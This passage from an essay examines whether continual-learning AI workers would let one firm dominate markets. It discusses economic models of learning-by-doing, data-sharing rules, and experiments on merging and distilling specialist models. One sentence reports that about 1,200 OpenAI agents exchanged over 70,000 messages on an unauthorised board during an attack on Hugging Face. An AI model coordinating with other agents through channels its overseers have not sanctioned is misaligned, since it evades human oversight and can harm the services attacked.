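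Hagiu (2024) applied the distinction to large language models in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*. A customised model such as ChatGPT Enterprise improves as one company's employees use it, without passing what it learns to the general model, which makes it harder for the company to switch suppliers. Hagiu asked whether a data-portability rule could help, and whether it would have to cover the supplier's data as well as the customer's. For a continually learning AI, the scope of the rule would determine how much the customer could take to a new supplier, because a file of past conversations might contain only a small part of what the AI had learned from them.

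When products learn in both ways, customers have a reason to care which one other customers choose. Hagiu and Wright show this with two free products that both start with no experience. In an example where $\delta$ is again 0.9, serving the whole market adds 2 units to a product's value from the next period on, and a customer's own use adds another 1 after one period. If customers choose the outcome that is best for them as a group, any quality advantage is enough to win. If they all expect one firm to win, the other's product must be better by 0.9 units. This is because a customer who tries the less popular product for one period delays what the popular one learns about them, a loss of 0.9 units. A famous developer could therefore win with an inferior AI because businesses expected it to win.

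Expectations of this kind are weaker than they are for a social network, where users join to reach each other. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that customers rarely notice how other people's use improves a product, so most will judge it by its current quality. They add that a firm can buy data, whereas a social network cannot buy the people its users want to reach. A few large farms, hospitals or law firms can sometimes supply enough data. In speech recognition, better algorithms and public datasets have removed most of the value of a firm's own customer data. A firm that learns from data also has to keep collecting and cleaning it, while a marketplace can become more valuable with very little work by its owner. Hagiu and Wright (2021) therefore warn businesses, in *Is knowledge power?*, that learning from customers does not guarantee a lasting barrier to entry.

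Some of these points apply better than others to AI workers. A developer can buy text and images but may not be able to buy a year's experience of running a factory. Business buyers with a large contract at stake are also more likely than consumers to consider which supplier will be ahead in five years.

### Customers who differ and rivals who must pay to enter

Because Hagiu and Wright assume that all customers are identical, one firm wins the whole market in every period of their model, even if neither firm can learn. The model can therefore explain which firm wins, but it cannot show that the market for continual learners will become concentrated.

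Real customers want different things. One law firm wants an AI that writes short memos, and another wants one that cites every case. Suppose customers are spread evenly between those who prefer the leader's style by 3 units and those who prefer the follower's by 3. Suppose also that the leader's experience makes its product 2 units better for everybody. If each firm sets the price that earns it the most this period, the leader gets 61% of the customers and the follower keeps 39%. The leader would need an advantage of 9 units to take them all.

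The follower's 39% share also lets it keep learning. If both products have the same cap, the follower will eventually reach it, and the two will each end up with half the market. If learning goes on for a long time, the leader gains experience faster, and the gap may grow past 9 before the follower can catch up. So the cap on learning matters here too, but now it affects whether the market has one firm or two.

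Luis Cabral and Michael Riordan published the classic model of such a market in 1994. Their firms sell differentiated products and cut their costs by producing more. Under conditions they identified, the leading firm is more likely to win the next sale, and its chances improve as its lead grows. The feedback loop in Patel's argument can therefore exist even if customers aren't identical, though the follower still has some chance of making each sale.

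Cabral and Riordan also found that two evenly matched firms earn less when they can learn from experience, because each cuts its prices to get that experience first. By contrast, Hagiu and Wright found that the prospect of learning increases the profit of the firm whose product has the higher standalone value, if both firms learn equally well. Sutskever's prediction that rivals will push each other's prices down fits the case of evenly matched firms, but he would need another reason to expect low prices once one company is clearly ahead.

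*Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1988) identifies conditions under which learning leads to a monopoly and others under which competition continues. The cost of entry is important. Hagiu and Wright's losing firm pays nothing to stay in the market, so it is always ready to take over if the winner charges too much. In a 1985 version of Dasgupta and Stiglitz's paper, which has the same title, the entrant must pay a small fixed cost that it cannot recover. In a central example, the possibility of entry then has no effect on what the incumbent does.

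A small cost can have such a large effect because an entrant that expects a more experienced rival to undercut it expects no future profit with which to repay even a small outlay. It therefore stays out, and an incumbent that knows this can charge as if the entrant did not exist. In the example with a cap of 2, the incumbent could charge at most 2 above cost while an equally good but inexperienced rival stood ready to sell, but could charge whatever customers would pay if that rival had to spend money to get ready.

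The cost of entering a market would be substantial for developers of AI workers. A developer that wants to sell an AI radiologist needs hospital contracts, regulatory approval and engineers who understand scanners before it can make a sale. We should therefore expect rivals to put less pressure on an incumbent's prices than Hagiu and Wright's model implies, unless some of them have already paid these entry costs.

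### Moving from one field into the next

Patel's scenario requires one company to lead in nearly every field. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, modelled how leadership might spread. In their model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to spend on quality. User data make quality cheaper to produce, so the firm with more customers can improve its product at a lower cost and so attract more customers. They find that such markets tip towards monopoly under very mild conditions, after which neither firm has much reason to innovate.

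Prüfer and Schottmüller then add a second market where data from the first are also useful. A firm that dominates the first market can enter the second with an advantage over any firm that starts without such data, and it may then be able to enter a third. They call this a domino effect. For example, a company whose AI handles insurance claims might expand into fraud investigation and then into insurance litigation.

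Hagiu and Wright did not study connected markets, but we can use their formula to estimate roughly how much learning in one field helps a firm in another. In the case where learning is capped at 10 units, suppose half of what an AI learns in one field is useful in the next. An AI that has reached the cap then enters an empty field with 5 units, and a newcomer would need an advantage of 2.82 to beat it. If a specialist has already learned everything in that field, the entering AI needs an advantage of 1.31, compared with 4.14 for an AI with no useful experience. In this example, transfer lets the larger firm win empty fields easily, but a specialist that got there first can still keep its market.

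Hagiu and Wright argue that firms can often reuse much less data across applications than outsiders suppose, because different applications use data in subtly different ways. They were writing in 2021 about algorithms that each did one narrow job. A large language model uses the same training for law and medicine, so their argument is harder to apply to its general abilities, but it may still hold for what an instance of the model learns on the job.

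The two models also differ in what a firm that has fallen behind can do. In Hagiu and Wright's model, it can sell at a loss to gain customers and their data. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model has no explicit prices and leaves out this option, which is one reason to expect its markets to tip more easily. Hagiu and Wright's model seems to fit large AI companies better, because they can afford to buy customers with low prices. A startup that cannot raise the money to do this is in the position Prüfer and Schottmüller describe.

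Economies of scope, meaning savings from producing several things together, could also favour a generalist. *Neural Network Effects*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, summarises a paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra on the AI market as of October 2024. Training a leading model then cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while running it was relatively cheap, so a larger firm could spread the training cost over more customers. A single model could also serve many industries, from copyediting to healthcare diagnostics. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the market could tip towards a monopoly or a small group of firms, despite the fierce competition at the time.

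Suppose that training a general model costs 100 and learning each field costs another 10. A generalist in ten fields spends 200. Ten specialists who each train their own general model spend 1,100 between them. But if they rent one general model and split its cost, each pays 10 for its share and 10 to learn its field, so the total is again 200. Economies of scope are a good argument for having few general models, but they favour a single firm across all fields only if specialists cannot rent or download such a model on reasonable terms.

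The owner of the general model might refuse those terms. Korinek and Vipra worried that large technology companies that also control computing or data could cut off rivals that need those resources. Nadella argued that a model company would lose its business customers if it competed with them. Specialists can also use open models, as Harvey does, although an open model a year behind the best may not be good enough for every field.

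Besides the data feedback loop, Korinek and Vipra described a second loop in which a leading laboratory uses its AI to build the next AI. This loop needs no customers and has no obvious cap like the one in Hagiu and Wright's model. A laboratory could pull ahead through its own research without its AI learning any occupation on the job, so a single firm could still win the market even if customer data quickly lost their value.

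### Making the leader share

If a leading firm's experience protects it from competitors, a government could require the firm to share what it has learned. Prüfer and Schottmüller conclude that markets need not tip toward a single dominant firm if competitors share their user information. Korinek and Vipra recommend wider access to training data and common technical standards that would make it easier for customers to switch.

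Hagiu and Wright are more cautious about data sharing, because a firm that expects to receive the incumbent's data free has less reason to offer customers low prices to collect its own. They find that sharing helps customers if the entrant's product is not much better than the incumbent's, but can hurt customers if the entrant was already close to winning.

In the example with a cap of 2, the benefits of data sharing usually seem to be larger than the harms. Suppose the entrant knows that it will receive all of the incumbent's data after one period. If the two standalone products are equally good, the sharing rule is worth 18 units to each customer in present value, because the incumbent can no longer charge for its experience. Customers lose only if the entrant's product is between 0.27 and 2 units better, and then they lose at most 1.71 units. A regulator who did not know how good the entrant's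 product was would have a fairly good case for requiring sharing, at least in this example.

The example assumes that the incumbent has finished learning before the rule takes effect. A firm deciding whether to enter a field that no AI has learned yet would also consider that it might soon have to give away whatever it learned there. If learning is expensive, the firm might wait for another to go first. The rule could then give customers more AIs to choose from in fields that AIs had already learned, but fewer in other fields.

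Privacy rules can have the opposite effect from data-sharing rules. If customers share less data, every firm learns more slowly. This delays an entrant trying to catch up but does not hurt a leader that has already learned all it needs. Hagiu and Wright point out that a rule that treats both firms alike can therefore strengthen the leader. For example, if hospitals stopped sharing records after one developer's AI had learned radiology from them, they would protect their patients' privacy but also make it harder for other developers to compete.

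### When a second firm pays to learn a field

Sutskever expects rivals to avoid a field that someone else has learned. Whether they do depends on the cost of learning it and the profit left when two firms share it. Suppose that learning a field costs 10, and that a second seller could earn 1.5 a year for five years before the technology became obsolete. It would earn 7.5 in total, 2.5 less than it spent, so it would stay out. If a better learning method cut the cost to 5, the second seller would make a profit of 2.5. Discounting its earnings at about 10% a year would shrink that profit but not eliminate it.

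The same reasoning gives the number of firms a field can support. The profits in the table below are again invented, and each firm's profit falls as more firms compete.

| Sellers in the field | Yearly profit of each | Profit of each over five years | Highest learning cost at which this many firms can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
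| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The field has one seller when learning it costs 10, two when it costs 5, and at least four when it costs 2. Cheaper learning removes the protection that Sutskever's specialists rely on, because a company that has spent years on litigation can no longer assume that the expense of learning the subject will keep others out.

It also weakens a pioneer that has learned every field. Suppose one company is alone in 100 fields and earns 4 a year in each. A rival can spend 5 to enter one field, then use the profits to enter another. In each field it enters, the pioneer's income falls from 4 to 1.5. Patel's case for a single winner therefore holds only if learning is cheap enough for one company to cover the whole economy but expensive enough to keep everyone else out. Both can be true for a while if the pioneer has far more money than its rivals or starts years before them,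 but they are hard to combine if several rich companies have good learners.

A low learning cost encourages firms to enter a market only if they can still make some profit when they compete. If customers chose on price alone, even a learning cost of 1 would keep the second firm out, as in Dasgupta and Stiglitz's example.

The conclusion also changes if learning becomes cheaper for some firms than for others. Suppose that an AI that already knows 50 occupations can learn another at a cost of 5, because much of its experience transfers, while learning a second occupation still costs 10 for an AI that knows only one. The generalist can then profitably enter any specialist's field, but a specialist cannot afford to enter any of the generalist's. Two or three generalists of similar breadth could still enter each other's fields at a cost of 5, so customers would have a choice of suppliers, but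 few of those suppliers would be specialists.

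## Experiments on combining what many copies learn

Patel's claim that a single model would hold every skill in the economy depends on pooling what its copies learn. Researchers have run many pooling experiments since 2022, mostly with a handful of specialist models that learned from prepared datasets instead of from jobs. Some of the pooled models kept nearly everything the specialists had learned, and others lost most of it.

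### Training one model on all the experience

The most direct method is to pool the experience before any learning. Each instance sends the developer a record of its tasks, its actions and how well they worked. The developer then shuffles the records from every job and trains one model on them.

The shuffling is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting. A neural network doesn't store each skill separately, so radiology and tax law rely on many of the same weights. Training adjusts those weights to reduce errors on the current examples. If the examples are all about tax, the calculation leaves out any radiology errors the adjustments may cause. Mixing the examples brings errors from both subjects into the calculation, so training settles on changes that work reasonably well for both.

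Mixing doesn't entirely remove the conflict. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a small model meant to run on the user's own device, points out that joint training has to reconcile updates that may compete. The drawback of training in one field after another is that the finished model may depend on their order.

Joint training still does well in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, a careful comparison by Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Duke University. They took four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights and trained each on two sets of three skills. One set consisted of mathematics, following detailed instructions and querying databases. The other consisted of three tasks that take many steps: household chores in a text simulation, online shopping and, again, database queries. They also trained a specialist for every skill. A single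 jointly trained model achieved between 92% and 104% of the specialists' total improvement, where a figure above 100% means it outdid them.

The drawback is that the developer must hold everybody's records in one place and be able to grade the results in every field. To add a 51st occupation, the developer would need to mix in records from the other 50 again. Xie and colleagues note that changing the training in one field may force the developer to retune the whole run, whereas separate specialists can improve independently.

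### Adding up the changes to the weights

With model merging, the experience never has to leave the place where the copy worked. Each copy learns its job, and the developer collects only the files of weights and combines them by arithmetic. The classic version is task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined as follows. Subtract the starting weights from each trained copy's weights, which leaves the changes that training made. Add up the changes from all the copies, multiply the sum by a scaling number, and add the result to the starting weights:

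$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the list of starting weights, $\theta_i$ is the list for copy $i$, and $n$ is the number of copies. The developer tries several values of the scaling number $\lambda$ and keeps the one that scores best on examples set aside for the purpose. If $\lambda$ is $1/n$, the formula gives the average of the copies' weights.

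Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, radiology training moves it to 0.56, and tax training moves it to 0.47. The changes are +0.06 and −0.03. With $\lambda=1$ the merged weight is 0.53, and with $\lambda=0.5$ it is 0.515. Neither matches the value that the radiology copy or the tax copy learned. Researchers call this interference, and it can happen to billions of weights at once. It does little harm if tax training barely changed the weights that matter most for radiology.

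Ilharco and colleagues trained eight copies of an image-recognition model, each on a different task, such as reading traffic signs or classifying satellite photographs. Merging two copies produced a model with, on average, 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. The best merge of all eight had 91.2%. Training on different tasks changed the model's weights in nearly unrelated directions, which helps to explain why the changes interfered so little with each other. The main exceptions were similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) introduced the term "weight disentanglement" for the condition that makes this merging possible, which is roughly that each copy's changes affect the model's behaviour only on that copy's task.

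The 91.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the model could already do part of the work before specialist training. The largest of the three image models averaged 64.8% before that training and 94.0% after it, so it began with 69% of the specialists' accuracy. If the 91.2% came from that model, merging preserved about 72% of what the specialists gained from training, which is the figure that should matter to a company that pays to send its AI out to work.

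Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, merged language models with up to 64 billion weights, combining between two and eight specialists in tasks such as summarising and answering questions. With an 8-billion-weight model, the merged model reached 66% of the specialists' performance when they combined two, but only 39% when they combined eight. When they started from a version of the same model already trained to follow instructions, the figure fell only from 91% to 86%. Some of that 86% is probably ability the instruction-trained model had before the specialist training. But larger models merged more successfully whichever version they started from, and the largest instruction-trained ones came close to the specialists' performance.

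Researchers have also tried to reduce interference by changing how the copies are averaged. A method called TIES discards each copy's smallest changes. For each weight, it then checks whether the remaining changes add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example above, it would keep the radiology change and drop the tax change, since 0.06 is larger than 0.03. Yadav and colleagues found that plain averaging did about as well as such refinements in their largest instruction-trained models.

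The largest set of merges comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They built 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine fields, five of them branches of mathematics and the others physics, chemistry, biology and programming. They measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and found that on average it followed a simple curve:

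$$L(N,k)=L_\infty(N)+\frac{A(N)}{k+b}$$

$N$ is the size of the model, $k$ is the number of specialists merged, and $b$ is a small constant. With each specialist the developer adds, the second term shrinks and the loss approaches the first term, a floor that is lower for larger models. Merging five or six of the nine specialists gave roughly 85% to 90% of the improvement.

The theory behind the curve suggests that a company merging hundreds of specialists would dilute what each one alone had learned. It assumes that every specialist's changes get an equal share of a fixed total weight. As the number of specialists grows, changes they all share survive, but changes only one of them made shrink towards zero. In an equal merge of 923 occupations, whatever is peculiar to radiology would enter at 1/923 of its original strength. The average loss could therefore level off even as each occupation's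 particular skill faded. The developer could increase the total, but that would also amplify the conflicting changes.

Accuracy alone wouldn't justify merging, but merging saves storage and computation. At two bytes per weight, a model with 35 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes, while 923 full copies take up about 65 terabytes. Xie and colleagues computed their merged weights in minutes on ordinary processors, although they still needed graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models) to find out which merge was best.

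### Training one model on the specialists' answers

Distillation also starts from finished specialists, but it combines their outputs rather than their weights. In the simplest version, each specialist attempts many tasks, the developer discards the wrong solutions, and a new "student" model trains on the rest. This requires transferring only the recorded solutions.

In a more elaborate version, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student attempts the tasks itself. Software sends each attempt to the specialist in that field. At every token, the specialist model computes how likely it would have been to produce each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those. With $K$ specialists, training minimises

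$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_i(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the task plus the answer so far, $T$ is the length of the answer, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_i$ are the probabilities from the student and from specialist $i$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. It is zero when they match. The student gets corrections on its own mistakes, which might never occur in a specialist's recordings. In return, the developer has to run the specialist models throughout the training. For work that takes many steps it also needs somewhere for the student to act, which for an accountant would mean a working copy of a client's books.

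Developers already pool specialists this way before they release a model. *Motif 3* (2026) combined seven, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) combined five, in subjects from web programming to general knowledge. The KAT-Coder report chose distillation because merging specialists, or training in one field after another, improves one skill and degrades another, which it calls a see-saw effect. These specialists learned from tasks the developer had prepared, so this is evidence about pooling specialists, but not about pooling what an AI learns at a customer's office.

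When Xie and colleagues used models with 8 billion weights, distillation from recorded solutions, on-policy distillation and merging each kept 97% to 99% of the specialists' gains. On-policy distillation took 383 GPU-hours for one set of skills and 416 for the other, while distillation from recorded solutions took 26 and 18, not counting the work of making the recordings. Merging was less reliable in smaller models, keeping 87% of the gains on average at 1.7 billion weights. Across the four models, it kept 97% when the three skills were different and 88% when they overlapped. Models specialized in accounting and auditing may therefore be harder to merge than models specialized in accounting and surgery.

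These specialists had stayed close to their common starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied six that had moved much further away. The researchers, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou and several universities, gave each copy of a 35-billion-weight model two stages of extensive training. Plain averaging preserved 24% of the specialists' gains, the best merging method 42% and ordinary on-policy distillation 30%. The pooled model did worse on multi-step business tasks than the model all the copies had started from.

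Distillation is harder when the student differs greatly from the specialist, because the student's attempts no longer resemble anything the specialist would have produced. Liang and colleagues measured this difference by comparing each model's 32 most likely next tokens. At the start, the two lists shared 69% to 86% of their entries, depending on the field. General reasoning had the least overlap and was also the hardest to transfer. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) attributes the success of its four-field distillation to a student that had not deviated much from its teachers.

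Liang's team raised the recovery to 97% with several changes. They started from the average of all the models, which brought the student closer to every specialist. They trained on questions that a specialist answered correctly and the original model did not, and gave all the specialists equal weight so that fields with long answers could not dominate. They also kept a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher, to limit how much the student forgot. Without this copy, recovery at the end of the main stage was 61% instead of 91%. A short second stage then repaired general reasoning.

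The six specialists averaged 73.7 points on the tests and the original model 70.1, so the 97% refers to a gain of less than four points. Liang's team also measured four of the six skills on private tests that outsiders can't check. The rival methods may be better than they appear. Every trained method in this comparison used the same learning rate (how much each training step changes the model), but Xie and colleagues found that training on recordings worked best at about five times the rate that suits on-policy distillation. The merging results don't depend on a learning rate, but Liang's team reported task arithmetic at only one scaling value, while Xie's team tried several.

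*No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) covers the fields closest to real occupations. It pooled specialists in medicine, law, finance, tool use and instruction-following into a model with 4 billion weights. Plain on-policy distillation recovered 43% of the specialists' gains overall, but none in medicine. The paper's own method starts from the average of the specialists and tests the student model after every 25 training updates. Wherever the student is still far behind a specialist, the method adds 0.3 times that specialist's weight changes directly to the student's weights. This recovered 87% of the gains, and 76% in a model with 1.7 billion weights.

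| Specialists pooled | Model size | Merging alone | Plain on-policy distillation | Improved distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different skills (Xie and colleagues) | 8 billion | 99% | 98% | – |
| Three overlapping skills (Xie and colleagues) | 8 billion | 99% | 99% | – |
| Five fields, including medicine and law (Kim and colleagues) | 4 billion | – | 43% | 87% |
| Six skills after extensive training (Liang and colleagues) | 35 billion | 24–42% | 30% | 97% |

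The 87% is an average of five percentages. If we instead add up the points gained, as the other two teams do, the same model recovers 95%, because a very large improvement in tool use outweighs the shortfalls elsewhere. Customers care more about the results in their own field. The pooled model recovered 78% of the specialist's gain in law and only 63% in medicine, so a firm that sold only the medical specialist would still have had a better product for hospitals.

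### Sharing notes and skill libraries

Agents can also share what they learn without changing any weights. After a task, an instance writes down what worked, and software files the note under a suitable heading. Before a similar task, another instance searches the collection and reads what it finds. A skill library works the same way but stores procedures or small programs, such as a script that reconciles two ledgers. Any instance can run these without understanding how they were developed.

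Sharing notes means transferring only text and requires no training, but every instance has to read the notes again each time it uses them. Agents can exchange text on a large scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board during the attack on Hugging Face in July. Those agents were sharing information about a single operation, which is much easier than sharing the knowledge needed for an occupation.

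The combined notes soon become too long for each instance to read in full. Suppose 1,000 insurers each have an instance with eighty pages of notes on handling claims. At 500 tokens a page, the 80,000 pages come to about 40 million tokens, twenty times what Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in at once. The instances must therefore search the collection or read summaries of it. A summary is likely to leave out an unusual case that only one insurer has seen, and a search helps only if the instance knows what to look for.

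Some knowledge, which philosophers call tacit, doesn't fit into notes. The biologist whom Patel met at dinner could tell a macrophage from a dot that only looked like one, but she might not have been able to write down how. An instance that had learned the same distinction from thousands of slides would have it in its weights, and its written advice might amount to "look closely at the edges". It could send the slides to the other instances, but they would then have to train on them, as in the first method.

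### Whether a skill copies like a file

People who expect it to be easy to pool what AIs learn often think of pooling as copying. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises economists who picture future AIs as many agents that trade with one another. It argues that people have to trade and negotiate because they can't merge their minds, but that AIs could merge theirs. In its example, an AI that had mastered contract law would share the relevant weights "like copying a file", giving the receiving AI years of experience within milliseconds.

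A commenter replied that solving continual learning might make it harder for AIs to share skills. If each instance keeps updating its own weights, instances of the same original model may stop being compatible, and the only way to pass on a skill would be to clone the whole instance. If instances instead remember everything in enormous context windows, one could send another the relevant passages, but those might depend on other things the first instance had learned, even the way it used certain words. If the memory is made of numbers that are neither weights nor plain language, it might be difficult to extract one skill without damaging it. The commenter still thought AIs would probably be much better at sharing skills than people are.

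An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the worry about weights. They added the specialists' changes to a student after ordinary distillation, in the same proportions that had worked well when the changes were spread over the training. Recovery fell from 43% to 23%. The specialists' files were intact and came from the same ancestor, but distillation had already altered the student, so the changes no longer fitted it.

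More training can repair this kind of damage, as the success of their full method shows. Liang's team needed 585 GPU-hours to pool six specialists, or about 18 hours on their 32 chips. The "milliseconds" figure therefore applies to cloning an instance, not to adding a skill to one that has learned something else. This may not matter much for the market, because a company that can pool its instances' experience overnight, with small losses, is nearly as far ahead of human training as one that can do it instantly. But the method requires specialists that descend from the same model and share its architecture, so a company couldn't use it to absorb a rival's experts.

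The rest of the argument under the post was about how much there is to share. The post's author thought each job required little specific knowledge, since people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years and spend part of that time on general skills an AI would already have. Another participant expected a single model that could learn any job quickly, but not one that knew every job at once, because new situations would appear at least as fast as models gained the capacity to absorb them. They also disagreed about forgetting, which the author presumed continual learning would solve. That is true almost by definition if solving it means that one instance keeps its own skills, but the instance still might not be able to take in skills from a thousand others.

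### A central model and its specialists

Beren Millidge's "hive mind", the central model that would distil specialized agents' learning in batches, avoids some of these difficulties. As Patel described it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, each agent would have the skills for its own job plus what the researcher Andrej Karpathy called the "cognitive core", general ability without much stored knowledge.

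If new agents started from the updated central model after each batch, they would have little time to drift apart. Monthly batches might keep them similar enough for merging or simple distillation to work, while yearly batches might produce specialists as different from one another as Liang's. There would probably be enough computing power for monthly batches. If computing time rose in proportion to the number of specialists, pooling 923 of them at Liang's rate would take about 90,000 GPU-hours, or nine hours on 10,000 chips. The largest commercial models would need far more, but a company that could afford to run so many agents could probably afford that too.

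Frequent batches would also give the central model more chances to forget. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, a single round of on-policy distillation lowered scores on skills it didn't train by 2.5 points on average, though by less than a point in their largest model. If the average loss recurred every month and nothing repaired it, scores would fall 30 points in a year. Using old versions of the model as extra teachers could limit the loss. Neither Xie's team nor Liang's tested a second round, in which copies of the pooled model would be sent out to learn again.

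Another gap is the small number of skills combined. Wang and colleagues extended their merges to sixteen fields, including Japanese, Korean, medicine and recognising emotions, and loss kept following the same curve. But sixteen is far fewer than 923 occupations, and loss averaged over fields doesn't show whether the medical skill survived. The specialists in all these studies also learned from prepared tasks, usually ones with an answer that software could check. None learned a job over months in a workplace from a supervisor's remarks, and the tests were mostly exam questions and simulations. A pooled model could score well on those tests and still not do a radiologist's job well enough for a hospital to keep it.

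In real workplaces, copies would also learn things that contradict each other. One insurer may want its claims instance to pay small claims without asking for receipts, while another may want a receipt for everything. Both instances would have learned correctly, but if the developer averages them, the result may be an instance that asks for receipts about half the time. To be useful to both insurers, the central model would have to store each one's preference. Storing the preferences of thousands of employers in every occupation could take much more capacity than storing the skill of handling claims.

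## Comparisons of specialist and generalist models

In 2023, OpenAI's general model GPT-4 beat Bloomberg's finance model and Google's medical model on most of the tests used to compare them. Sutskever's view of specialists implies that a company that has concentrated on one field should have a model there that generalists can't easily match.

### Finance and medicine in 2023

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, had collected financial documents for about forty years. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, Irsoy and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 50 billion weights on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It did well against open models of similar size. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) then gave GPT-4 several of the same tests.

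| Financial test (scores out of 100) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence of news is good, bad or neutral | 51 | 86 |
| Classifying headlines about the price of gold | 82 | 86 |
| Picking out names in loan agreements | 61 | 57 |
| Answering a series of questions about a company's accounts | 43 | 76 |

Bloomberg had not released its model, so Li's team took the model's scores from Bloomberg's paper, and the two models may not have answered exactly the same questions. Different questions could explain the small gaps, but hardly those of 33 and 35 points. GPT-4 was almost certainly much larger than Bloomberg's model. A model of GPT-4's size trained on Bloomberg's documents might have beaten GPT-4, but customers could choose only between the models that existed.

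Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model given extra training to specialize in medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. About six months later, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 90.2% without any change to its weights. For each exam question, software looked up similar questions in a practice set and added them to the prompt, along with reasoning GPT-4 had written for them earlier. The software then asked GPT-4 the question several times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and took the most common answer.

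The medical practice questions still helped, but GPT-4 used them as text and needed no special medical training. Like stored notes, a collection of such questions would work with any supplier's model, whereas a developer that had trained a model on them would have to repeat the training for each new model.

### Whether practice in one field helps in another

A generalist would be hard to beat if practice in one field improved its work in the others. Researchers can check this by using reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics alone, then testing it in other fields. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

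Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Test | Before (%) | After training on mathematics only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exam questions | 37.6 | 40.2 |
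| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 |

Scores in programming and science improved a great deal. The large gain in planning is probably exaggerated, because the starting model had not been trained to answer questions and may often have failed to give its answer in the required format. Healthcare scores rose only 2.6 points, so training in mathematics may do little to help a company move into medicine.

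The training method also affects whether a model's gains in one field carry over to others. When Huan and colleagues trained the same model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, its mathematics improved, but its healthcare score fell to 34.8% and its instruction-following score fell to 42.3%. They also tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics, and for most of them the gains had not carried over to other fields.

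Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results in a model with 4 billion weights in *Where and What to Reward?*. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on one programming test from 58.5% to 82.9% but left its score on graduate-level science at 43.4%. They also trained a copy on ordinary chat requests, using a second model to score the replies. This raised its score on a standard mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.2%, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics.

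The model probably learned the mathematics from its original training text, and practice at either chatting or mathematics made it better at using what it had learned. This would explain why chatting helped almost as much as doing mathematics. A survey of training environments, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), gives a similar explanation. Mathematics, programming and science transfer well because they make up so much of models' training text, while fields with little coverage there gain little.

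Practising mathematics did not carry over to chat nearly as well. On a test of open-ended requests, where a judge model compares two replies, the copy that had practised mathematics won 29.9% of the time, while the copy that had practised chat won 61.2%. A checker that grades only the final answer does not reward clearer writing.

The strongest evidence for transfer probably comes from training on logic puzzles. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles alone, with no mathematics problems. Their measure of its best achievable performance on very hard mathematics rose from 16% to 36%.

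Still, a developer can't count on such gains. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

Cheng's team explains this with a simple theory. A model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Practice makes some strategies more common and others rarer, and it affects new problems that look like the ones in training. In an idealised case, the chance that the trained model picks a strategy that works on a new problem $x'$ is

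$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\mathcal M\mid x')=\frac{\pi_0(\mathcal S\cap\mathcal M\mid x')}{\pi_0(\mathcal S\mid x')}$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training, $\mathcal M$ is the set of strategies that work on the new problem, and $\mathcal S$ is the set that training favoured most. Suppose a model used algebra 40% of the time, trial and error 30%, working backwards 20%, and drawing up a table 10%, and that practice favoured algebra and working backwards. If a new problem yields to working backwards or to a table, the model's chance of choosing well goes from 30% to 20/60, or 33%. If only a table works, its chance falls from 10% to zero.

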